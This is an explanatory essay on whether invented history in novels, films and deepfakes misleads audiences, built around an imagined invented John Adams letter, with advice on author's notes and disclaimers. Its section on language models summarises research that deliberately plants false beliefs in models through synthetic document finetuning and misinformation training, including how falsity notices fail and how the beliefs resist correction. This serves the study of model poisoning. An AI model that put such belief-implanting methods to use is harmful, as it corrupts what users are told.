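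A week later, the students answered questions about the texts in their own words. When a clip agreed with the text, students who had seen it recalled about 50% more of the shared information than those who had only read the text. When the clip contradicted the text, they often gave the film's version, in some cases up to 50% of the time. *Benefits and Perils of Using Movies in Education* (Kuepper-Tetzel, 2016) reports that students were three times as likely to remember the film's error as the correct detail from the text. They made these errors even though they had read the correct details during the experiment, whereas most people who read a novel about Adams will never have read his letters.

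Before each clip, students received a general warning, a specific warning or no warning. The general warning, that the film might contain inaccuracies, did little good. The specific warning described the error and corrected it, and students who received it gave the film's version much less often. Butler told the university that the specific warning had "completely negated" the effect, but it is safer to say that it "substantially reduced" the effect, as the paper's abstract does.

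A follow-up with 54 more students had the same results. *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that students who gave the film's version were often confident it was right, and that some thought they had read it in the text. This combination is especially harmful to the factual record because a student could sincerely cite a textbook for something a screenwriter made up.

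Some history teachers hope to avoid the problem by asking pupils to find a film's mistakes. Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012), in *Positive and negative effects of monitoring popular films for historical inaccuracies*, tested this exercise in two experiments, again with accurate texts and clips that each contained one error. Kuepper-Tetzel reports that viewers found only 35% of the errors. Viewers told to look for errors picked up as many false details as those who were not, and viewers sometimes repeated an error even after spotting it. They repeated far fewer once the researchers told them exactly what the film had got wrong. A correction can therefore help even after the film, which is encouraging for authors who put their notes at the end.

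### Whether the effect grows with time

In one experiment, false claims in a story became more persuasive over time. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, had 81 people read either a control story or one that contained true and false claims about the real world. In an earlier study with a similar design, characters claimed that toothbrushing is bad for your teeth, or that most mental illness is contagious. Some participants in the 2007 experiment rated their agreement with the claims straight after reading, and others did so two weeks later.

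According to *Stories in Action*, a review of research on stories, false claims in a story had a large immediate effect on readers' beliefs and a larger one after two weeks. True claims had no effect. Readers who answered immediately were less certain of their beliefs than usual, but those who answered two weeks later were as certain as usual.

Psychologists call this pattern a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive after a delay because people forget their reason for distrusting it. Studies outside fiction have had trouble reproducing it. Gillig and Greenwald, in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran the same experiment seven times with 656 people in total, using messages from sources with low credibility, and the effect never appeared. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, later produced it reliably, but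 only under certain conditions, one of which was that people noted the important arguments in the message, which few people do with a novel.

The immediate effect is better supported. *Fictional narratives change beliefs (1999)* consistently reproduced the finding that readers come to accept what characters say about the real world. It failed to reproduce a related finding that stories persuade students less when set at the students' own university.

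A false claim about Adams may mislead people no more in a novel than in a leaflet. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared stories with non-narrative messages such as brochures. Stories had a stronger lasting influence on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but the two formats didn't differ in their effect on beliefs.

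Some fiction doesn't seem to change beliefs. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) asked 37 people about their belief in conspiracies after showing them an episode of *The X-Files*, a television series about government conspiracies, and asked another 41 before they watched it. The episode did not make viewers more inclined to believe in conspiracies. Most people already have some opinion about whether governments hide things, but very few have one about what Adams did on a particular evening, so readers probably resist an invented letter less.

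### How people lose track of the source

The usual explanation is that people remember information from a story for longer than they remember where they got it. Appel and Richter suggest that readers absorbed in a story form vivid memories of its events, with images and feelings much like those of something they had witnessed, but make little effort to store the source of each piece of information. On their account, readers can still connect the information with the story and discount it soon after reading. Later they forget the source, or no longer connect it with the information, which then feels like ordinary knowledge.

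Marsh and colleagues' earlier results support this account, because their readers were good at identifying what they had learned from a story soon after reading it but worse after a week. The film students who thought they had read an error in the text had also mistaken its source. A reader of the Adams scene might remember a tired man writing by candlelight and forget that the image came from a novel.

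Forgetting the source can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) read children in their early school years stories containing correct and incorrect facts. Only the older children later gave the stories' errors as answers, even though they remembered sources better than the younger ones. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) also argues that keeping track of sources can't fully explain how people separate fact from fiction.

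Another possibility is that readers never question the detail. Appel and Richter describe a theory that people accept a statement in the course of understanding it and need a separate effort to reject it. Someone absorbed in a story seldom makes that effort. If this is right, a reader can remember that the Adams letter came from a novel and still believe it was real, because nothing prompted the reader to ask whether it was invented.

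Telling people that a story is fiction may not change how they read it. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, gave 1,742 people a short story, introduced as based on either true or fictional events, and found no difference in reading behaviour. However, *Amazing but true*, a study of readers' enjoyment, suggests that people rely more on stories presented as factual when they update their ideas about reality.

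### Warnings about AI-generated content

Recent experiments with deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered videos of people doing or saying things they never did) show that people can know a video is fake and still believe what it shows. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a minute of apparently secret footage in which John Carter, a fictional local official, admitted taking a bribe. Some first read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the confession.

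The second experiment compared both warnings. Participants rated how likely the video was to be fake on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes).

| Video and warning | Thought Carter guilty because of the video | Average rating for "is it a deepfake?" |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 62.5% | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 1.88 |
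| Control, confession covered by noise | 10.4% | 0.00 |

The specific warning convinced many people that the video was fake, but nearly half of those who received it still used the confession as evidence against Carter. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake accepted that it was fake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment had a similar result with a story about a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat.

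The generic warning made people less sure of Carter's guilt without persuading them that the video was fake. It also made them less likely to believe a genuine video of the same confession. A general disclaimer on a historical novel could likewise lead readers to doubt the true parts.

These results have a serious weakness as evidence about real beliefs. Carter doesn't exist, so participants who called him guilty may only have been describing the story they had seen, as a filmgoer can call a fictional murderer guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although nothing in participants' written explanations suggested confusion about it.

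*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, that used a witness instead of a confession. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman named a local politician as the driver. The warning said the video had been flagged as a deepfake, so its content was likely to be false. It made people less sure of the politician's guilt, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had not seen the video did.

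The researchers then also tried to discredit the witness by introducing her as a publicity seeker with convictions for fraud. The warning and this introduction together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. One possible explanation is that participants knew somebody had hit the victim, and the warning gave them no other suspect. A correction may work better if it includes what really happened.

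A general warning that something is fake does little to help people identify it. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* showed people four authentic videos and one deepfake. After a warning that at least one was fake, only 21.6% selected only the deepfake, and nearly half selected more than one video. A novel with a general disclaimer gives readers a similar task, but it may contain hundreds of details.

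There is less evidence about text, although text matters more for an invented letter. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read a misleading article written by AI. Warning them that AI can make mistakes did not by itself reduce the article's influence, but a warning combined with a later correction eliminated it. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* reports that specific advice helped people judge AI-generated images. Clark and Lewandowsky also cite a 2025 study in which labelling online content as AI-generated reduced belief in it but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it.

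An "AI-generated" label also indicates only how a text was produced, not whether its contents are true. A model could just as well have produced an accurate summary of the letters of 3 July. Someone who saw the label above the invented Adams letter might assume that AI had transcribed or modernised a real one.

### What to put in an author's note

The film experiments suggest that an author's note should identify the important inventions and say what the evidence shows instead. A general disclaimer, such as one calling *The Crown* a fictional dramatisation, should help much less, because most viewers already know that and it doesn't tell them which scenes to doubt.

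Research on memory outside fiction mostly supports this. Higham and colleagues (2017) gave people false information about something they had already seen and warned them afterwards. A warning that identified the affected test questions eliminated the effect of the false information, but a general warning that some of the information was false did not. A second experiment with a different kind of test had the same result. *Specific media literacy tips* also cites a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) which found that specific warnings work better than general ones. However, readers of an author's note have to remember it themselves, since nobody will tell them which questions about Adams to be careful with.

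The deepfake results seem to contradict this, because in the second Carter experiment the specific and generic warnings reduced average ratings of guilt by about the same amount. But "specific" meant different things in the two studies. The film study's warning named a false detail and gave the true one, while the Carter warning said only that the whole video was fake, which is closer to printing "a novel" on a title page.

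*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) compared a detailed warning with a general reminder that people don't always check facts. The detailed warning explained how misinformation in general can keep affecting people after it is corrected. It helped more than the reminder, but participants still relied to some extent on what they had been told was wrong.

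For the Adams scene, "Some events have been invented" would therefore be a weak note. A note that dates Adams's genuine letters to 3 July would be stronger, because it gives readers a true detail to remember in place of the false one. Scientific American's *We're Only Human* similarly explains that specific warnings work because students can remember both the film's version and what really happened.

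Drawing attention to an invention without correcting it may even be harmful. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) tried to make readers better at judging what they read in stories, and found that pointing them towards errors could backfire. This is a reason to be cautious about printing invented passages in italics without explaining why.

Spearing and colleagues mention research on an "implied truth effect", in which labels on some misleading items lead people to assume that unlabelled ones are accurate. A novelist who lists only some inventions therefore needs to say that the list is incomplete. Novelists can't list every minor invented detail, but they can correct the letters, quotations, dates and deeds that a reader might repeat.

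It is less clear where the note should go. The film students received their warnings before each clip, while the corrections that helped in the error-spotting study came after viewing. *The continued influence effect and situation models* discusses a theory that when people learn a source is unreliable only after they have formed a picture of events, they may store that fact separately and lose the connection over time. On that theory, a line above the invented letter should protect readers for longer than a note at the back of the book, though a specific note at the end should still do some good.

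### Novels read for pleasure

All these experiments used short materials, and most tested people within two weeks. A novel takes many hours to read, and its readers may have no reason to think about Adams's letters until years later. The effect could be larger than in the laboratory, since repeated reading strengthened it and a long novel may mention the same invention many times. It could also be smaller, because people forget most of what they read and no test prompts them to recall it.

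The errors in the short-story experiments were also mostly incidental facts about the world. Readers may be more suspicious of a dramatic turn in the plot than of a date mentioned in passing. If so, they might rightly doubt a quarrel between Adams and Franklin that the novelist invented for the plot, but accept an invented date on a letter.

Volunteers in an experiment have to read the warning, whereas many readers of novels skip the author's note or stop before they reach it. Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on the screen for at least five seconds, and note that people may not notice the subtler labels used elsewhere. Other readers choose historical fiction because they enjoy the history, and some look things up afterwards, which participants in these experiments had little chance to do.

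The experiments also end once participants have answered the questions, so they measure whether people believe an error but not whether they later repeat it where others would trust it.

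## Whether language models learn labelled fiction as fact

Researchers can choose exactly what a language model reads and question it as often as they like, whereas they can't control what a novel's readers see or remember over the years. Most experiments of this kind come from AI safety research, in which people deliberately plant a false claim in a model and study how the model behaves. None of the experiments described here used a historical novel, but in one of them the researchers marked the false text as false, which is close to printing "Invented letter" above a letter from John Adams.

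These researchers say a model "believes" a claim when it answers and acts as if the claim were true. Some also check whether the model's internal activity for that claim resembles its activity for true statements.

### How a model can learn the letter and not the notice

During training, a model works through a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more likely. The quantity it reduces is called the loss:

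loss = −Σ log p(next token | all the earlier tokens in the passage)

The training loss adds up the model's prediction error on every token in the passage, and it is calculated the same way whether or not the passage is true. A notice saying that Adams never wrote the letter adds a dozen or so tokens, but the model is still trained to predict every word of the letter below it.

The notice could make a difference, because the model predicts later tokens from earlier ones, including the notice. A model might learn to expect a letter home from Adams on 2 July 1776 only in texts that follow such a notice, or it might learn simply that Adams wrote home that day. Either would help it predict the labelled letter, so minimising the loss does little to favour the first. When a student later asks what Adams wrote after the vote, with no notice in the conversation, a model that learned the simpler association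 may describe the invented letter.

Long books make this worse. If a novel is too long for the model to process in one piece, the model processes most of its chapters without the title page.

### Forty thousand documents for one false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly training can implant a claim in a language model. Their most successful method, synthetic document finetuning, further trains a model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. For each claim, they started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model then generated 40,000 documents that such a world might contain, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mixture.

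They did this separately for 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | What the claim contradicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Nothing the model has read | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. |
| Before the training data ends | Reports of recent events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. |
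| Subtle | Technical knowledge | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious | Basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

The researchers tested whether a planted claim had spread to the model's other knowledge by setting tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It had to write code for a smart oven, give safety advice for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models used the planted claims in most of these tasks, except when the claims were egregious.

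Next, the researchers tried to get the models to abandon the claims. They told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Most claims persisted, although the egregious ones were weaker. The models' replies often defended the claims with supporting details from the training documents. Giving a reasoning model more time to reason made almost no difference.

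Putting a claim in the model's instructions worked less well. The model used the claim readily but often gave it up when challenged.

The researchers looked for internal evidence using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model treats a statement as true. Standard probes classed most of the planted claims as true. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and real facts. They found one for most claims, but not for any of the claims about events after the training data ended, or for three of the five about earlier events. An invented Adams letter resembles these claims because it is specific, plausible and hard to rule out from general knowledge.

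Results were sometimes inconsistent across tasks. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to check a passage. A single factual question may therefore not show what a model has learned.

### Documents marked as false

In a test reported in an appendix, Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another version added a longer preamble that identified the false parts. Both notices weakened models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous notice, which called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

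When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and identified the documents as false, but they had still learned the claims. The longer preamble closely resembled the specific warnings that helped students watching historical films, so an author's note that works well for readers may do little to stop a model from learning fiction as fact during training.

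One instruction did stop the models from learning the claims as fact. For this test, the researchers trained on conversations between a user and an assistant instead of documents. Each conversation began with a system prompt that stated the false claims, labelled them false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the prompt after training and questioned the model normally, it did not treat the claims as true in any of the grades they tested.

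Further tests showed that both the conversation format and the instruction to pretend mattered. A falsity notice in the conversations, without the instruction to pretend, again weakened belief only in the egregious claims. The instruction to pretend, placed above ordinary documents, stopped belief in the egregious claims and considerably weakened belief in the others on one test, but it did not prevent belief in them altogether.

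Slocum and colleagues think that training mostly changes whatever the model is doing during training, so training it while it plays a role would change how it plays that role but not its ordinary answers. They consider this explanation likely but did not test it directly.

### Whether a novel counts as pretending

In the experiment, an instruction to pretend protected the models from learning the text as fact, but a statement that the text was false did not. This suggests that John Searle's distinction between asserting something and pretending to assert it may also matter in training. Fiction might then be safer than a false report with a warning on it. A novel has a narrator, scenes and private thoughts, and a model that has learned to predict novels might associate their events with that kind of writing rather than learn them as fact.

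But novels don't contain instructions to pretend. Most fiction in training data is also running text, and even an explicit instruction only partly worked in that format. The Adams letter is easier to mistake for fact than the novel around it, because someone who copies out the letter leaves out the narrator.

The closest match to the successful experiment is the chat in which the novelist asks the model to write as Adams and the model replies with the letter. If a company later trained a model on that conversation, the letter might do little harm. But once somebody posts the letter on a web page, it is an ordinary document, and a model trained on that page would probably learn it as fact, even with a note above it saying that Adams never wrote it.

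Models keep some fiction separate from fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability of each answer. They paired each fictional name with a real one of the same type, such as Sherlock Holmes with Arthur Conan Doyle. On average, the model gave famous fictional names a 0.2% chance of being real and their real partners 99.4%. Its training data presumably includes many texts about Holmes, most of which treat him as a character.

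Synthetic document finetuning damaged this ability. Sutradhar and Roger used it to train 25 copies of the model on one false fact each, then repeated the test. The average probability that the models assigned to famous fiction being real rose to 6.3%. For names that the researchers had made up, such as the Ondari River, it rose from 0.8% to 34.3%. Training on documents that presented one false claim as fact had made the models more likely to accept other false claims that the documents never mentioned.

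All these names are wholly fictional or wholly real. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about fiction as neither true nor false, and it left out any fictional term that overlapped with the real world. This makes the experiment cleaner, but historical fiction consists of such overlaps. Adams and the vote are real and only the letter is invented, so a model's ability to identify Hogwarts as fictional doesn't help much.

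### Plausibility, repetition and variety

Slocum and colleagues were generally more successful at planting false claims that were more plausible beforehand. They measured plausibility as the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success between claims.

The researchers also varied the number of documents, testing 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens, though less plausible claims needed more. For plausible claims, a smaller set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a large set used once, so repeated copies of a single text can contribute to belief.

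When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, the models' belief in the claims stayed about the same. Earlier work by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues had suggested that models learn to rely more on sources that look trustworthy. If the newer result also holds for ordinary training, an invented letter on a page of holiday quotations could influence a model nearly as much as one on an archive's website.

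Models used a claim more widely when trained on varied documents. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, models trained only on paraphrases of one description did as well on direct questions about the claim as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks that depended on the claim indirectly.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, found something similar with invented events. They had GPT-4o make up 100 events, list the people, places and details for each, and write about them as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models got better at multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the documents, and larger models improved more. Scores rose well before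 the strongest model could recite all the documents word for word. Training on the lists alone helped least, even though the model nearly memorised them.

Some of this improvement may not reflect knowledge of particular events, because scores also rose on questions about events the researchers had left out of training. The experiments compared document styles, not labels, so they don't show whether a notice would have helped.

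A thousand identical copies of the Adams letter might teach a model to quote it when asked. Articles, timelines and lesson plans that each mention the letter in different words would probably do more to make the model use it in other tasks, such as writing a biography. Retellings are also likely to leave out the label, as happened with the Voltaire quotation.

### When the story outlasts the detail

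A model that gives a false answer does not always act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models favoured the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

The researchers also used the models' answers in a game where a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight city cards. The rule uses only the model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" Training on false statements raised the rate of picking the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over matched training on true statements. Other mistakes also increased. One model, Gemma-2-9B, fell from 88.1% to 61.7% accuracy, much more than picks of the false capital could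 explain.

Slocum and colleagues had earlier found that planted claims carried over well to other tasks. The difference may come from the training text, since Tian and Rizoiu used short statements built from templates, while Slocum and colleagues used long, varied documents. The tasks also differed, so this is only a guess.

Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various matters and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

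In 15 of 36 answers, the model said that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number of arrests as 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13. A follow-up varied the number and the wording separately. The model learned the false story from passages that said "arrests for arson" even when they gave the correct number, 24.

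An invented letter could have a similar effect. A model might not reproduce the letter's wording or its mention of supper, but still generate the false claim that Adams wrote home on the night of the vote. Searching for phrases from the letter would not find this error. People also tend to remember the gist of a story longer than an exact figure.

Later corrections helped less than one might expect. In one version of the capitals experiment, the researchers replaced the true statements with false ones, then retrained the model on the truth. The retrained model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but scored 10.8% in the game, slightly worse than guessing. In another version, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, and the corrected model scored 82.7%. This version is closer to the Adams case, because his genuine letters would remain in the training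 data.

### Filtering and source tags

Developers could try to leave fiction out of the training data, but they would lose a lot. Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) compared two versions of BERT, an early Google language model, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and some 7,000 novels. They concluded that fiction mainly gives models the ability to invent plausible people. A novelist who asks a model for a letter from Adams depends on much the same ability.

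BERT dates from 2018 and is very small by current standards, and Roland and So studied language, not whether a model takes a novel's events as fact. Regardless of their findings, filtering would catch novels with a title page and a publisher but miss a letter copied from a novel onto a history website.

A more promising idea is to keep the fiction and tag it. Every document would begin with a short code for its type, such as novel or court record, and the model could learn to treat the types differently. Slocum and colleagues put a tag at the start of their synthetic documents for another reason, to stop models from mentioning the planted claim in unrelated conversations. The tag reduced these mentions, but the models still treated the claim as true when asked about it.

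Sutradhar and Roger made a language model's belief in false facts depend on a tag. They wanted a single model that would accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, so they trained it on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in a tag at the top. They compared three learning rates, which set how much training adjusts the model at each step. At the lowest rate, the model believed the false facts only when the tag was present, but at the higher rates it also believed them without the tag. Training on tagged documents alone caused the same problem, so they added ordinary conversations with no tag or an empty one.

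Tags could therefore keep fiction and fact apart, but only if developers tuned the training carefully and checked the result. These tags also contained the facts and did not mark anything as fiction. Someone would still have to decide which tag each page should get. A notice, a watermark or file metadata could help if it was still attached, but a letter signed "John Adams" with none of these would probably get the tag for historical documents.

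### Bixonimania

The invented disease bixonimania is a test of labels outside the laboratory. In 2024 researchers posted two preprints (papers not yet reviewed by a journal) about the disease and stated in them that the research was made up. Chatbots nevertheless described bixonimania as real, and a peer-reviewed article cited the invented research before the journal retracted it.

The notice failed with people as well as chatbots. Anyone who read the preprints carefully should have seen it, so whoever added the citation may have found the reference elsewhere or read very little of the source. The citation also gave the disease support from a reviewed article, just as *Bartlett's* gave support to the Voltaire quotation.

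The case can't show whether the chatbots learned about the disease in training or retrieved the preprints from the web, because users would have seen much the same answer either way.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by switching off search and comparing models whose training data ended before and after the preprints appeared. The comparison gets harder with time, because newer training data also includes reports that the disease was a hoax.

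The difference matters because retrieval is easier to fix. A model that has just retrieved a page still has the notice in its context, and the models in Slocum and colleagues' experiments could recognise such notices when asked. Before any special training, Sutradhar and Roger's model almost always named the source of any false fact it accepted from its prompt. A developer can therefore have the model check each retrieved page for such a notice.

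Bixonimania was also an unusually easy word to plant. Nobody had used it before, so a search would have found little except the invented research, whereas a search for John Adams and July 1776 immediately finds the genuine letters.

### An invented Adams letter in the training data

A model is more likely to believe the letter because it is plausible, mentions a real vote, and repeats a phrase that Adams really used. Very little contradicts it. The genuine letter of the next morning reads as though Adams were telling Abigail the news for the first time, but a model would need to compare the two letters to notice the conflict.

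A language model is much less likely to learn the sample letter written earlier for the novelist as fact, because the letter would supply far less text than the experiments used. The letter is about 100 tokens long, so it would take 10,000 copies to reach one million tokens, the low end of what Slocum and colleagues needed. Their false documents also made up half of the documents in the training run, while 10,000 copies of the letter would make up one token in a million in a training set of one trillion tokens. The experiments don't establish whether the number of copies or their share of the text matters more.

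Tian and Rizoiu changed a model's account of the fires with only 100 passages. But those passages made up nearly 2% of a short training run, and the arson rumour had spread widely years earlier, so the model may already have been trained on it. A letter would probably have no noticeable effect if it stayed in one novel, but if it spread to thousands of pages, in many retellings, it might become part of what a model treats as history. The experiments give little reason to think that a notice on the original would prevent this. Fewer copies might be enough for someone like Mary Ann Gill, the Sydney girl who eloped in 1848, because there is so little genuine text about her.

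The missing experiment would use invented documents about real historical figures. Researchers could write letters for well-documented people such as Adams and obscure ones such as Gill, and prepare each letter in several forms: with no label, under a one-line notice, with a full author's note, inside a chapter of a novel, and as a reply to a user's request for fiction. They would train otherwise identical models on different numbers of copies, from one to 10,000, mixed into a large body of ordinary text. Control models would train on genuine but little-known letters, to show how often a model learns a true document at each number of copies. With search switched off, the researchers would ask the models what each person wrote and when, and have them write short biographies, since a false letter might appear there even if the direct answers were correct.

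## How labels are attached, and which survive copying

A label on an invented letter helps only the readers who see it. Film and television producers have been labelling invented history the longest, but most of their labels come at the start or end of a programme, far from any line a viewer might quote.

### Disclaimers on screen

Producers use an opening title such as "inspired by real events" to indicate roughly how closely a docudrama follows the facts. The title can overstate this, as "This is a true story" arguably did at the start of the Netflix series *Baby Reindeer*. In a closing disclaimer, usually in small type among the credits, the producers acknowledge that they changed or made up characters, dialogue and incidents.

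Lawyers write closing disclaimers largely with courts in mind. Daily Journal's *Legal considerations for movies and TV shows claiming to be based on* describes a suit that the law firm Mossack Fonseca brought against Netflix over a film about the firm. The film opens with "Based on actual secrets" and ends with a notice that it is fictionalised and isn't meant to reflect any actual person or history. In 2020 a federal court in California found that no reasonable viewer would take the film as asserting objective fact, relying partly on those two statements. But nobody can take the closing notice literally, because the firm was real, and viewers can't use it to work out which scenes happened.

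The best-known dispute over a disclaimer concerned *The Crown*, Netflix's series about Queen Elizabeth II. In 2020 Britain's culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, asked Netflix to add a notice saying that the series was fiction, and Netflix refused. The argument returned in October 2022, shortly before the fifth season. *Netflix adds 'fictional dramatisation' disclaimer to The Crown after fury* (Taylor, 2022) reports that the former prime minister John Major called scenes of Prince Charles plotting to oust the Queen "malicious nonsense". The actor Judi Dench then asked for a disclaimer in an open letter to *The Times*. *A Netflix notice reminds viewers, and Judi Dench, that 'The Crown' is* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) quotes her complaint that drama blurs accuracy and sensationalism more freely as it approaches the present.

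Two days after the letter, Netflix called the series a "fictional dramatisation" in the YouTube description of its new trailer. TVLine's *The Crown* (2022) notes that the same sentence had long been on the series' Netflix page. The trailer itself did not include it, according to The Independent, so anyone who copied the clip to another site copied it without the label.

Major objected to particular scenes, which the label did not mention, though Netflix could fairly say that viewers already knew they were watching a drama. A sentence saying that Major denied those scenes would probably have been more useful, since general warnings achieved little in the experiments on films. Major could at least deny the scenes in public, which Adams cannot do.

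### The annotated script

Producers often keep a much more precise record of what they invented, but audiences rarely see it. In an annotated script, the writer or a researcher numbers each scene or line and notes beside it whether it comes from a source, alters one or is invented. Sourced lines have a reference that others can check. The production's lawyers use the notes to find risky statements, and its errors and omissions insurer may do the same. This insurance covers producers and distributors against claims such as defamation.

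Channel 4, a British public broadcaster, asks programme-makers to number the cells in their scripts precisely and put a date and time on each version. For programmes with many factual claims, it recommends footnotes citing any source that isn't confidential. The Knowledge, a British production guide, advises producers to establish at the start which parts of a story are fact and which are pure fiction. This is sensible because a writer who waits until the last draft may not remember where a phrase came from.

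For the Adams scene, part of an annotated script might look like this:

| No. | Script | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adams tells a servant that New York did not vote. | Documented: New York abstained. Invented: the servant and the conversation. |
| 2 | He writes: "The greatest Question is decided." | Altered from his first letter of 3 July and moved to the night before. |
| 3 | He writes that he wants only his supper and a letter from Abigail. | Invented. |
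| 4 | He seals the letter. | Invented. No letter from that night is known. |

The second row is the most valuable because readers can learn from it that the line comes from a genuine letter, with its wording and date changed. With an ordinary disclaimer, they would know only that some dialogue is invented.

Lawyers read scripts for legal risk, not to protect the factual record. David Albert Pierce, an entertainment lawyer, advises filmmakers to have the screenplay checked for defamation before production and to change the names of real people, especially in unflattering roles. Changing names also prevents invented quotations, because nobody can attribute an imaginary delegate's words to Adams. But if the film keeps Adams's name, lawyers may pass his invented lines without comment, because he died in 1826 and they have little reason to worry about what a film says of him. The screenwriter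 John August tells writers that they will have to make some things up because "characters can't be found in court testimony", and leaves the legal checking to the studio.

A model can draft an annotated script along with the scene, which would have taken a human researcher days. If the novelist published the annotations online instead of filing them, anyone who searched for a suspicious line would find it listed as invented, even if the line had been copied without its label. This works only if the annotations are correct and readers who doubt a line search for it.

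### What broadcasting and documentary codes ask for

Under the Broadcasting Code of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, a drama based on fact should not portray people, organisations or events in a way that is unfair to a person or organisation. Ofcom's *Guidance notes on Section Seven* (2021) adds that it "may help avoid later complaints" if audiences can tell a reconstruction of actual events from a drama loosely based on them. This advice does not require a disclaimer on every docudrama.

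Channel 4 is stricter about programmes that claim to be dramatised documentaries. It says they must be faithful reconstructions, with the same journalistic rigour as factual documentaries. Programme-makers should normally make clear which kind of programme theirs is. The distinction is also useful for AI-written scripts, because a user who asks for a "docudrama" could mean either kind.

Labelling doesn't satisfy every duty in the Code. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes a complaint against ITV by a woman who recognised details of her father's murder in the crime series *Scott & Bailey*. Under one part of the Code, broadcasters should reduce the distress that programmes about past events, including factual dramas, may cause to victims' relatives. Telling the relatives that a scene is fictional may not make it less distressing.

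Ofcom did not regulate Netflix throughout the argument over *The Crown*. That is changing. In May, Ofcom's *Stronger protections for UK audiences under new content and accessibility standards* (2026) announced a draft code for streaming services with more than 500,000 UK users. The draft gives people the same protection from unfair treatment on those services as on broadcast television. Ofcom took comments until 7 August and expected to publish the final code later in the year.

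Stephanie Jenkins, a co-director of the Archival Producers Alliance, found that some documentary producers were already using generative AI to make false historical footage and artefacts with little or no disclosure, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance*. The Alliance is a group of researchers and filmmakers founded in 2023. In PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, the founders explain that documentaries depend on viewers believing that what a film presents as true is true.

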